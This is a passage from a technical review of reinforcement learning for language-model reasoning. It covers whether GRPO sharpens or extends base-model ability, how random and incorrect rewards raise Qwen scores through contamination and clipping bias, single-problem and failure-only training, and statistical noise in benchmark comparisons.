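| 11–14 operations | Above zero | Pass@128 rose after training on 11–14 operations |
| 15–20 operations | Near zero | Pass@128 rose after training on 11–14 operations |

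The largest rise in pass@128 was 42 points. During training, the reward climbed for models that practised on problems with 9–12 or 11–14 operations. It levelled off for those that practised on 7–10, which the base model could mostly do, and on 17–20, where successes were too rare to learn from. Zhang and colleagues call the range where reward climbed the "edge of competence".

Pass@128 did not rise on the easy problems partly because it was already near 100%. MATH-500 has the same limitation, since the base model in Yue and colleagues' study already had a pass@256 of 96%. When the base model scores this high, a test can detect lost coverage but has little room to detect new ability.

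The most informative result is the improvement on problems with 15–20 operations. The model that improved had never practised on problems that long, so training can't simply have reinforced its rare successes on them. It must have learned something from problems with 11–14 operations that also worked on longer ones. The model had already seen all the operations in pretraining, so the new ability was to carry out more of them in a row without a mistake.

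The pretraining data also mattered. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on zoo stories with 2 to 20 operations, mixing in different small shares of school stories with only two operations or leaving them out. They then ran GRPO on an equal mix of zoo and school stories at all lengths. Models pretrained with no school stories, or only 0.1%, did not learn to solve longer ones. Models pretrained with 1% learned to solve school stories with up to 20 operations, and their pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

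The 1% figure is not a general threshold. One percent of this pretraining data is still 100 million tokens. In another experiment, school stories made up only 0.1% of pretraining but covered all lengths, and reinforcement learning on zoo stories alone substantially improved the model's performance on school stories. The content of the pretraining examples therefore mattered as well as their number.

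Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed amount of computing between GRPO and mid-training, an extra stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning that trains a model on next-token prediction with selected data. Their mid-training data were worked solutions, mostly with 11 to 14 operations. Spending 20% of the computing on GRPO gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11–14 operations, while 80% was best for 15–20. On the hardest problems, combining the two stages beat GRPO alone by up to 10.8 points. With larger budgets, however, GRPO alone had the highest pass@128 on those problems.

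Mid-training may also help explain why Qwen models respond to reinforcement learning much better than Llama models do. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues in which Llama models performed comparably to Qwen models after mid-training on structured reasoning data.

### How far the small models can speak for large ones

The experiment shows that GRPO can expand the range of problems a model solves, at least when measured with up to 128 samples, under conditions where the researchers knew all the data the model had been trained on. This refutes the claim that reinforcement learning can only sharpen existing ability, but how often real training runs meet those conditions remains unknown. The models are at least ten times smaller than those in most other experiments here, the language has a vocabulary of 2,200 tokens, and every problem uses the same four arithmetic operations.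 A large model's pretraining data covers most school mathematics many times over, so it is hard to identify problems at the edge of its competence.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on two ways of solving arithmetic problems with relabelled digits. Forward reasoning applies the operations in order, while backward reasoning starts from the result and undoes them. The forward method suits problems that ask for the result, and the backward method suits problems that ask for an unknown starting value.

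Three versions of the model learned the forward method, the backward method or both, and each scored about 80% on short problems. GRPO on longer problems then produced very different results:

| Methods taught before GRPO | Accuracy on longer problems after GRPO |
|---|---|
| Forward only | About 60% |
| Backward only | About 50% |
| Both, chosen at random | At least 95% |

The third model learned to choose the method that suited each problem and became more accurate at carrying the methods out. Neither of the other two discovered the method it lacked, although that method would have raised its rewards considerably. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies in any run, but the runs used only 1,024 problems and at most 1,000 steps, so much longer training might produce some. The results still agree with Zhang and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning can improve and extend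 procedures a model partly knows, and they give no sign that it invents missing ones.

Cai and colleagues' curriculum raised pass@256 on mathematics, but it included fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions, so the gain can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

### Better sampling from the base model

If training only sharpens the base model's distribution, other ways of sharpening it should produce similar gains. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this without training or a verifier. Its method, power sampling, is designed to draw each complete answer with probability proportional to $p^4$, where $p$ is the answer's probability under the base model, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

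Lowering the temperature is similar to power sampling, but it adjusts the probability of each token without accounting for what comes later. Suppose one first token has a 40% probability and leads to a single answer, while another leads to three answers with a probability of 20% each. Squaring the token probabilities, as a temperature of 0.5 does, favours the second token by 0.36 to 0.16. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers, as power sampling can, favours the first by 0.16 to 0.12. Power sampling therefore gives more weight to steps that lead to one likely answer than to steps that lead to several less likely ones.

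Nobody can list all possible answers, so the method approximates the target. It repeatedly picks a random point in the text, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version according to how likely the two versions are. This takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The GRPO models in the comparison trained on the MATH problems:

| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
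|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

On MATH-500, power sampling gave the two Qwen models 86% to 87% of the gain from GRPO, while lowering the temperature alone gave 54% to 67%. The result for Phi, a Microsoft model, is less informative because GRPO hardly improved the model. Power sampling also kept answers varied. With it, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a higher pass@k on MATH-500 than with GRPO for every k above 1, and matched the base model's pass@k at large k.

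This is strong evidence that most of GRPO's gain on MATH-500 for these Qwen models came from sharpening. Some Qwen models improve even with random rewards, which supports the same conclusion (see "Wrong rewards that still raise scores"). But Karan and Du tested mathematics, Python, science questions and general helpfulness, which are all common in pretraining data. Favouring likely answers can't help when the model's likely answers are wrong, so the method would probably do much less for zebra puzzles.

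### Random search near the pretrained weights

*Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that random changes to a model's parameters can also produce large gains. The study tested 1,000 randomly changed versions of each of several Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Many of these versions did better than the original on some task and worse on others. Improvements were more common with larger models. Selecting the good versions worked as a substitute for ordinary fine-tuning, and combining several of them worked better still. On this account, a pretrained model is already close to many specialized versions of itself, and further training only has to change it slightly to reach one.

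Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but rejected this explanation. Changing a single block of the network recovered much of the improvement. Adding a random bias to the next-token scores, with every parameter unchanged, did as well or better on most reasoning tasks. They attribute the gains to producing varied answers, selecting among them and taking a vote.

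Under either explanation, a higher score is weaker evidence of a new ability, because random changes contain no information about how to solve a problem. That information comes from selection, which can only pick out something that already works. The gains from voting also depend on combining several outputs, whereas GRPO produces one model that does better on a single try. The two methods can reach similar scores but need very different amounts of compute to run.

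### Why tasks differ, and how to tell

These results suggest that the same algorithm has different effects depending on what the base model can already do. If the model can solve most problems within a few dozen samples, as on MATH-500, reinforcement learning can quickly raise pass@1, and so can many other methods. If the model can do each step but rarely completes the whole chain, training on problems of the right difficulty can also raise pass@k, though this takes more training on that kind of task. If the model cannot do a necessary step at all, GRPO has nothing to reinforce, and the model needs demonstrations or more pretraining first.

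A benchmark's category depends on the base model as well as the task. This may be why the AIME curves cross for Guru's 7B model but not for its 32B model.

To find out whether a particular gain is sharpening, researchers could combine several checks:

- They could draw thousands of samples per problem from both models, choose the best temperature and top-p for each separately, and use problems where guessing doesn't work.
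- They could give the base model a worked example of the answer format. For zebra puzzles, this would separate learning the format from learning to solve the puzzle.
- They could draw a second, equally large batch from the base model. If its pass rate on a problem is 1 in k, two batches of k samples will disagree about whether it can solve the problem 46% of the time, so some apparent gains and losses are pure chance.
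- They could compare the trained model with power sampling from the base model. If power sampling closes the gap, the gain was probably sharpening.
- They could test both models on problems longer or harder than any in the training set. A rise in pass@k there, with the reasoning checked, is the best evidence of new ability, because training never rewarded a solution to those problems.

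## Wrong rewards that still raise scores

If a model can already solve most of a benchmark's problems, training may raise its score even when the reward carries very little information. In the best-known demonstration, a Qwen model gained more than 20 points on MATH-500 after training with random rewards. This works mainly for one family of models on well-known mathematics tests, and researchers still disagree about why. Developers therefore still need accurate verifiers.

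### Random and incorrect rewards

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, with GRPO under several different rewards. The base model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. After 300 steps, the gains were:

| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | It matches the reference answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | It matches the most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
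| Incorrect | It matches that most common answer, using only problems where the most common answer is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | It contains a non-empty box | 13.8 |

Rewarding each answer with 50% probability, whether or not it was correct, produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Probabilities of 70%, 30% and even 0.1% eventually gave gains of 15 to 20 points. Rewarding no answers changed nothing, because every advantage was then zero.

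The effect mostly disappeared outside the Qwen family. On Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, random, incorrect and format rewards usually left scores flat or lowered them. The effect also shrank on new problems. On AIME 2024, random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the training data of every model in the study, rewards other than correct ones changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

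Part of the gain came from the model writing code more often. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained Python code, often followed by an invented output, although the model had no way to run code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. Training with any of the weak or wrong rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. Averaged over the rewards, 58% of the gain came from problems on which the model switched from prose to code.

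Shao and colleagues then encouraged writing code directly by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised the untrained model's score to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, so writing code helps only a model that does it well.

Code explains only part of the gains. When the researchers withheld the reward from any answer containing Python, format rewards stopped helping, but incorrect rewards still produced their full gain on MATH-500. The model is also extremely sensitive to its prompt, and even meaningless placeholder text can improve its score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same group, reports that an irrelevant prompt added 19.4 points on MATH-500 over Qwen's default prompt, nearly as much as training with coin-flip rewards.

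Shao and colleagues list ten recent papers whose conclusions about RLVR rested mainly on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also object that such papers understate what the base models could already do (discussed in "Noise, baselines and sampling budgets").

### Memorised test questions

One possible explanation is that Qwen's training data was contaminated with MATH-500 problems and their solutions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving a model the first part of a problem and letting it continue with its most likely tokens. They checked whether the continuation reproduced the missing words exactly and whether it contained the right answer.

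One MATH-500 problem is to find how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make $2^{24}$ a perfect nth power. Given only the first 40% of the problem's text, which doesn't mention $2^{24}$, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest and gave the correct answer, 7. Given the same text, Llama-3.1-8B generated a different question, about divisors, and answered that.

With the first 60% of each problem as the prompt, the models reproduced the rest exactly this often:

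| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Predictable wording can't explain this pattern, because Qwen's completion rate falls to zero on the newest tests and Llama's is low on all of them. Shorter endings are easier to guess, and even Llama completed 10% of the AIME 2025 problems when given 80% of the text.

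Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only 60% of each problem's text. It scored lower, 49.4%, on the complete problems in Shao and colleagues' experiment, which used Qwen's default prompt. The model had evidently memorized many of the answers, and the default prompt was poor at eliciting them. Training could therefore raise the score a lot without teaching the model any mathematics.

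### Freshly generated arithmetic

Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested whether random rewards help when the model has no memorized answers to recall. They wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps, combining whole numbers up to 100 with fractions, squares and cubes. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 5-step and 10-step problems, with 700 of each for training and 300 of each for testing.

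The answers are long decimals that the model almost never gets exactly right, so an all-or-nothing reward would rarely pay out. The researchers instead gave partial credit for being close. For an answer $a$ and a reference $b$, the reward was

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the right answer is 100, an answer of 99.5 earns about 0.75 and an answer of 90 earns 0.45.

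With this reward, the model improved steadily and passed the best result the base model achieved in 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and gave at most small gains, which faded as the problems grew from 5 steps to 10. Inverting the reward, so that worse answers received more, quickly ruined performance.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 come from contamination rather than from Qwen's mathematical strength. The evidence for the first claim is stronger than for the second. The new problems were unfamiliar, but the model also did badly on them, and being good at competition problems doesn't make a model good at ten-step decimal arithmetic. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether random rewards failed because there were no stored answers or because the model lacked the skill. Separating these explanations would require testing a model on unseen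 problems of a kind it already solves well.

### Strong ability without memorised answers

Wu, Wang and colleagues looked for such a task in *Mirage or Method?*. They argue that what matters is model-task alignment, meaning how well the base model can already do the task, as measured by pass@k. Wu, Wang and colleagues also ran the partial-prompt test on logic tasks, and sorted their combinations of model and task into three groups:

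| | Base model strong | Base model weak |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of contamination | Qwen on mathematics | No example |
| No sign of contamination | Both models on Operation and Counterfactual | Llama on mathematics; both models on SynLogic and other logic tests |

Operation and Counterfactual are parts of KOR-Bench. Operation problems use made-up mathematical operations. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B reproduced the rest of any Operation problem, even when given the first 80%.

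The researchers trained both models on mathematics problems for the mathematics tests and on SynLogic puzzles for the logic tests. The scores were:

| Model and test | Before | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Incorrect rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 71.0% | 57.5% | 57.0% |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2% | 82.4% | 53.6% | 60.8% |
| Qwen, Counterfactual | 17.2% | 79.6% | 30.8% | 12.8% |
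| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5% | 42.6% | 10.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4% | 76.0% | 69.2% | 70.0% |
| Llama, Counterfactual | 86.4% | 88.8% | 87.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 38.6% | 26.8% | 26.4% |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

Contamination does not easily explain the Operation results. Random rewards gave Qwen about half the gain from correct rewards, much as they did on MATH-500. They also helped Llama, which they had not helped with mathematics. A related method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains on the test questions and rewards the model's most common answer. It added 28.4 points for Qwen and 23.2 for Llama on Operation, but almost nothing for either on SynLogic.

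Other results fit the theory less well. Incorrect rewards lowered both models' scores on Counterfactual, where the theory predicts they would be fairly harmless. Random rewards raised Qwen's score on SynLogic by 8.7 points, although the model was very weak there. Average scores also don't clearly show whether a model counts as strong on a task, since Qwen counts as strong on Counterfactual at 17.2% and Llama as weak on MATH-500 at 32.5%.

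Some of the gains on Operation may come from learning to format answers properly. Rewarding format alone added 8.4 points for Llama, about as much as random rewards (8.8) and incorrect rewards (9.6). For Qwen, it added only 10.0 points, compared with 26.4 for random rewards. Scores change in steps of 0.4 points, which implies about 250 questions, so Llama's 8.8-point gain from random rewards is only 22 questions. The evidence that spurious rewards can work without contamination is therefore good for Qwen but weak for Llama.

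### A bias towards likely answers

Familiarity with a task can explain what a model has to gain, but not why rewards assigned by coin flip would improve it. A fair coin rewards right and wrong answers equally often, so its Youden's index is zero and training on it should not improve the model. This holds even if most of the model's answers are right, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. Answers that lose the coin flip are therefore penalised, and most of those are right too.

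Shao and colleagues suggest that the push comes from clipping, which in their setup had limits of 20% either way. In GRPO, once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, rewarded samples no longer raise it but penalised samples still lower it, so the average push is downwards. Once the probability has fallen by more than 20%, the reverse applies and the average push is upwards. Between the limits, random rewards and penalties cancel out.

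The limits are proportional to a token's starting probability, which gives likely tokens more room:

| Probability when sampled | Pushed up if below | Pushed down if above |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 68% | 102%, which is impossible |
| 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 2% | 1.6% | 2.4% |

Clipping can raise the probability of the 85% token but never lower it, and the same is true of any token that starts above about 83%. For an unlikely token, clipping starts to limit increases after a tiny rise. Over many updates, the model should drift towards what it was already likely to write. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that includes Python code, which happens to go with right answers, while Llama has no such tendency for training to strengthen.

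Oertell, Zhan and colleagues demonstrated a bias of this kind without a language model. They used a two-armed bandit, a problem in which a program repeatedly chooses between two options. Both options gave the same average reward, so there was nothing to learn. REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient method, did not push the program towards either option, but GRPO pushed it towards whichever option had been more likely at the start.

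They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with four algorithms. Its performance stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, which follow the true gradient more closely than the other two. GRPO and proximal policy optimization changed its performance considerably, and GRPO raised the score with one random seed but lowered it with another.

Clipping has an effect only when a batch of samples is used for several updates, because no probability has changed before the first one. Shao and colleagues removed this effect in three ways. They switched clipping off in one and changed the batch sizes in the other two, so that each batch produced a single update. None of these runs showed a reliable improvement or more use of code. But runs without clipping were very erratic, and some reached high scores by chance. The 2025 version of the paper left the exact mechanism open, while the 2026 revision presents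 clipping as the explanation.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found nearly the opposite when they repeated the random-reward training several times with Shao and colleagues' settings. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They also calculated that, at typical settings, the ordinary training update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

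That calculation is a weaker objection than the runs without clipping, because it compares the sizes of the two pushes but ignores their directions. Random pushes partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of updates, while the total effect of a steady bias grows in proportion to that number. If the correction always pointed the same way, it would overcome a ratio of 17 in only about 300 updates.

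Chen and colleagues instead tie the gains to the strength of the model relative to the problems. A Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on stronger reasoning rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, though training collapsed soon afterwards. It also improved with clipping. The small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained much less. When the researchers trained on harder AIME questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score fluctuated without improving, while two stronger models made early gains.

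They take the Llama result as evidence that contamination isn't needed for the improvement. This is weak evidence because they also state that both the Llama base model and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500. Their mathematical account doesn't explain the improvement either. It measures how much of the useful signal random rewards destroy, which on average is all of it. The amount destroyed is also the same for a group with 4 right answers out of 16 as for one with 12.

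### Looking for the stored answers

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen2.5-Math-7B for signs that training had made it retrieve stored answers. During training with incorrect rewards, the model's perplexity on MATH-500's answers fell, while its perplexity on the full text, including the questions, rose. It was getting better at producing particular answers while getting worse at predicting the text around them. In Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose.

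The researchers then traced the change to layers 18 to 20 of the network. When they restored the original weights in part of those layers, the trained model's accuracy on questions it had learned to answer fell from 98% to 86% on MATH-500 and from 88% to 72% on Minerva. It stayed at 70% on LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark.

Yan and colleagues also built an audit that checks layer 19 for signs of retrieval and, if it finds them, weakens 50 neurons there. They applied it to 128 MATH-500 questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The audit intervened on 79 of them, and the model then answered 19 of the 128 incorrectly. It never intervened on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench.

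This is direct evidence that some of the new correct answers depend on a retrieval mechanism, but it doesn't show that most do, since 109 of the 128 stayed correct. Some of those 109 may also come from memory, because the researchers found that other layers contribute to retrieval too.

Their method of choosing "leaked" questions is a weakness. They counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward, but a model can start solving a question for other reasons. In the layer experiment, the base model also scored 78% on their leaked MATH-500 questions, although they had chosen questions that it got wrong. They also treat Minerva as contaminated, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4% of Minerva's problems in Wu, Zhang and colleagues' test.

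### How the explanations fit together

These explanations are compatible. Contamination or strong ability could explain why a model's likely answers are right, and a bias in the algorithm could explain why training with uninformative rewards makes those answers more likely. Wu, Zhang and colleagues combine the two kinds of explanation. They argue that clipping favours Qwen's memorised answers on MATH-500 because the tokens in those answers are already very probable, but that it has little effect in 10-step arithmetic, where a typical token has a probability of about 50%.

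Contamination best explains why results differ between old and new mathematics tests, but it can't explain Qwen's gains on Operation, which prior ability explains better. The claim that memory is the only cause is therefore probably wrong. Wu, Wang and colleagues' claim that contamination "is not the underlying cause" is probably wrong too, if it is meant to cover MATH-500. Their own test found that Qwen2.5-7B could complete a fifth of MATH-500 problems from 60% of the text. A model that has memorised a problem will also have a high pass@k on it, so their measure of ability can't separate skill from memory on that benchmark.

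Only random rewards need a bias in the algorithm to raise scores. Format rewards give the model useful information (see "Rewards for format and checkable instructions"), and incorrect rewards may do so too. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers they rewarded were close to the right ones, so training reinforced mostly sound reasoning. The model also received a reward only if it stated an answer the verifier could read.

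The disagreement over clipping is unresolved. Results with random rewards vary so much between seeds that a few runs can support either side. Another possibility is that almost any disturbance helps Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because its default behaviour is so far below its best. An irrelevant prompt improves it, and random changes to the parameters of other Qwen2.5 models often improve them too. If so, random training would sometimes improve the model's default behaviour by chance, with or without clipping. That would explain why results vary so much between seeds, but nobody seems to have tested it directly.

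### Training on a single problem

Two other surprising results came from much the same setting. One is that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem can match training on thousands. The model answers the same problem again and again, and its score on other problems rises. Wu, Wang and colleagues tried this with a problem picked by the original method and with one or two picked at random:

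| Model and test | Before | Full training set | Selected problem | Random problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 71.0% | 65.2% | 58.7% and 63.0% |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2% | 82.4% | 69.2% | 60.4% and 67.2% |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5% | 42.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% and 2.4% |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 38.6% | 30.3% | 30.5% and 33.1% |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8% | 21.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% and 0.8% |

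Training Qwen on one problem produced 81% of the full gain on MATH-500 and no gain on SynLogic. Choosing the problem carefully helped only a little. A single competition problem can't teach most of the mathematics in MATH-500, so training on it must mainly bring out what the model already knows.

The SynLogic comparison was unfair in one respect, because the model never solved the selected puzzle at the start and so had nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with two other puzzles, one that Qwen solved in 5 of 16 attempts and one that it solved in 1 of 16. Both Qwen and Llama soon learned to solve them and improved on other puzzles of the same type, but neither improved on other types. Training on one puzzle can teach a narrow procedure, but it can't replace a training set that covers 35 kinds of puzzle.

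Shao and colleagues also found that one-example training worked on Qwen models and often failed on others. Their test was somewhat harsh because they used the same problem for every model, although the method's inventors suggest choosing one for each model, and they left out a term that encourages varied answers. Even Qwen2.5-7B reached only 54.8% on MATH-500 in their test, against 71.2% for the inventors' own trained model.

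### Training only on failures

A model can also learn from its mistakes alone. Failure-only training leaves correct samples out of the update, so it lowers the probability of wrong answers without directly raising that of right ones. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-7B reached 68.7% on MATH-500, close to the 71.0% from ordinary training and the 70.3% from training only on successes.

On SynLogic, the two halves of the signal were far from equal:

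| Model | Before | Ordinary training | Successes only | Failures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5% | 42.6% | 24.8% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 21.0% | 13.0% | 0.0% |

Ruling out mistakes helps when few alternatives remain, but an unfamiliar puzzle has too many. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time, and training halves the weight of every wrong answer. The right answer's share rises to 40/(40 + 30), or 57%. If the model starts at 1%, the same change raises it only to about 2%, because wrong answers still hold nearly all the probability.

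Failure-only training kept the models' answers more varied, which its supporters count as an advantage. But on logic puzzles, the extra variety came with lower accuracy because the model was exploring answers that were almost all wrong.

Failure-only training raised Llama's MATH-500 score by 4.4 points, about 70% of the gain from ordinary training. Yet Wu, Wang and colleagues classify Llama as weak at mathematics and conclude that the method brings no noticeable improvement in weak settings. Llama started at 32.5%, so it had far more right answers to shift towards than a model that starts at 0.8%. In this case, the starting pass rate seems to predict whether the method helps better than the "weak" label does.

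### What a test on a strong model can show

Testing only Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 could lead a researcher to underestimate how much reward quality matters, because correct rewards beat rewards assigned by coin flip by only 7.7 points there. In Wu, Wang and colleagues' experiments with the general Qwen2.5-7B, the gap was 13.5 points on MATH-500, and it was larger on the tasks where the model had more to learn, at 28.8 points on Operation and 32.4 on SynLogic.

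Testing a method only on tasks where the model is already strong therefore can't show that reward quality is unimportant. A good reward and a useless one can both bring out abilities the model already had, so the benchmark does little to distinguish them. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that this model can improve on this test without accurate rewards. On SynLogic, where the tasks were unfamiliar, the model mostly did not learn without them.

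Shao and colleagues recommend testing new methods on several model families and including a run with spurious rewards as a control. Suppose a new reward that needs no reference answers adds 24 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score. Random rewards add 21.4 points, so the new reward's advantage would be only 2.6 points. Each run in their setup took about 24 hours on eight GPUs, so a control takes little time compared with building a method on a false result. The control should use several seeds because random-reward runs vary so much.

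## Noise, baselines and sampling budgets

A reported gain can be wrong even if the benchmark is sound and the model has never seen its problems. Scores vary by chance between repeated tests of the same model and between training runs. Researchers may also test the base model under worse conditions than the trained one, or give it fewer attempts.

### Small tests

If a model answers N problems once each and gets a share p of them right, the standard error of its score is

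$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

The standard error of a benchmark score is roughly how far the score typically lies from the one a model would get on an unlimited number of similar problems. At 40% accuracy, it is 8.9 points on AIME's 30 problems and 2.2 points on a test with 500. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so an error of two or three problems is normal. A 95% confidence interval around a score of 40% on AIME runs from about 22% to 58%.

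A gain is the difference between two scores, and both have errors. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the gain is about 1.4 times that of a single score, or 12.6 points on AIME and 3.1 points on a 500-problem test. To be statistically significant at the 5% level, the gain must exceed about 25 points on AIME or 6 on the larger test.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits this error into two parts. Prediction noise arises because a model gives different answers to the same problem. Data noise arises because the test contains these problems and not others that would have served equally well. If $p_i$ is the model's pass rate on problem i, the two variances add up to the total:

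$$p(1-p) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{data}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{mean}\big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)}_{\text{prediction}}$$

Suppose a model solves ten AIME problems 90% of the time, ten 30% of the time and ten never. Its average is 40%, and its standard errors in points are:

| Samples per problem | Prediction noise | Data noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
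| 64 | 0.7 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

Drawing more samples per problem almost eliminates prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same problem, but doesn't reduce data noise, the variation due to which problems are in the benchmark. Data noise doesn't matter if the results are only meant to describe a benchmark's 30 problems, but it does matter for claims about competition mathematics in general.

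### Comparing models on the same problems

Comparing two models problem by problem greatly reduces data noise. A hard set of problems lowers both scores, so much of its effect cancels in the difference.

Suppose training raises the three pass rates in the example from 90%, 30% and 0% to 95%, 50% and 5%, a true gain of 10 points. The standard error of the measured gain depends on how the researchers test the models:

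| | 1 sample per problem | 64 samples per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Each model gets different problems | 12.8 points | 9.6 points |
| Both models get the same problems | 8.6 points | 1.7 points |

The gain is clear only when pairing and repeated sampling are used together. Wang found the same pattern on HumanEval's 164 problems. For a typical pair of models with about 50% accuracy, the smallest significant difference was 11 points without pairing or averaging, 8 with either one, and 2 to 4 with both. Pairing requires each model's result on every problem, so readers can't do it from published averages.

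### Repeating the training

Even an exact measurement of one trained model's score can't show how much that score depended on chance in training. The random seed sets the order of the problems and the answers the model samples during training, so runs of the same method with different seeds produce different models. If the standard deviation of scores between runs is 1 point, single runs of two equally good methods will differ by 2 points or more about 16% of the time.

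Published estimates of this variation differ widely. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trained models to write code, reports standard deviations across three seeds of 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and about 0.5 or less for a 32-billion-parameter model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning run, changing only the seed, and found that the variation between runs was about twice the test's sampling error of 3.4 points.

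Results vary most between random seeds when successes are rare. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained OLMo-2-1B on GSM8K problems using only the question as the prompt. The base model solved 0.23% of them. After 80 steps, one seed reached 8.9% and the other 1.3%, because the few early answers that happened to be correct dominated the updates.

Noise in reinforcement learning results is an older problem than language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes experiments from 2018 in which Henderson and colleagues changed only the random seed and got learning curves that didn't overlap.

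Pairing also helps here if both methods use the same seeds. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) compares its new method with DAPO on three seeds and finds gains of 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points. The mean is 3.15 and the standard deviation is 0.61, so the standard error is 0.61/√3, or 0.35. With only three pairs, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either way instead of the usual two, so it runs from 1.6 to 4.7 points. The gain is probably real on those 14 benchmarks, but the interval doesn't account for uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks.

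The method in *C-GRPO* (2026) beat GRPO by 4.1 points on GSM8K at equal compute. The gap was about the size of the standard error for a single run, so the paper claims only that the method is at least as good as GRPO.

### Which gains survived a retest

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much test conditions alone can change a score. They tested nine published models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, changing one condition at a time:

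| What changed | Largest effect on a score |
|---|---|
| Random seed for sampling answers | 15 points on AIME 2024, 13 on AMC 2023 |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 points |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | 8 points |
| Computing cluster | 8 points on AIME 2024 |

Instruction-tuned models also did worse without the chat template, the markers that surround user messages in their training data. Short output limits lowered scores by cutting off answers.

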